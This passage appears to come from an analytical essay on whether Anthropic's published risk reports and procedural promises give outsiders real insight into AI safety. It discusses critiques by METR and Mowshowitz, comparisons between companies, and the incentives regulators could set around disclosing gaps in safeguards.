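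### An empty judgement inside an exact procedure

The obvious objection is that a company could follow all these procedures, publishing on time, covering each required topic and logging its changes, and still call the risk low without good reason because that conclusion suited it. The outside check that Anthropic commissions about once a year wouldn't catch this, since it covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

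Anthropic has already kept one promise that had very little content. After finishing an internal report on data retention, it promised to publish a new goal on the subject within six weeks or announce that it would not. Five days before the deadline, it announced that it would not, because other internal processes would drive the work. It has made a similar promise to publish, on 15 January 2027, either a proposal for regulating the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided against one. Outsiders can check with complete certainty whether Anthropic keeps these promises, but they learn almost nothing about safety by doing so.

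A long report can also contain a weak argument, as METR found when it reviewed the February report. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic conceded versions of his objections at several points in the August report but didn't change its conclusions.

These criticisms also begin a reply, because METR and Mowshowitz could make them only after Anthropic had set out its reasoning. If the company had published only a score and a limit, the two critics could have disputed the test but would have had no argument to examine. Outsiders could also compare companies' reports, as Karnofsky expects, and a perfunctory report would then embarrass the company that published it.

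So far there has been little to compare. When Williams and Freund reviewed version 3.0, they knew of no other frontier company that gave such structured explanations of its decisions to proceed. They noted that Anthropic's reports overlap with what SB 53 and the EU's code of practice require. But much of the required material goes to regulators in confidence, so officials may be able to make comparisons that the public can't.

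The reports would also have to cover the same questions, because two companies may both describe their risk as "low" and mean different things. Anthropic has published a first set of the figures it proposed for tracking the pace of AI development, and wants embedded evaluators from several organisations to monitor them. If rivals published the same figures, outsiders could compare them directly, although they would learn more about the pace of development than about the danger.

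Comparing companies may even discourage candour, because a company that discloses an eleven-month gap in its safeguards looks worse than one that never searched for gaps. Companies could therefore learn to search less carefully. Regulators could reduce this problem by asking every company how it checks that its safeguards are running, how often it does so, and how many days each safeguard failed, which would force companies that hadn't looked to admit it.
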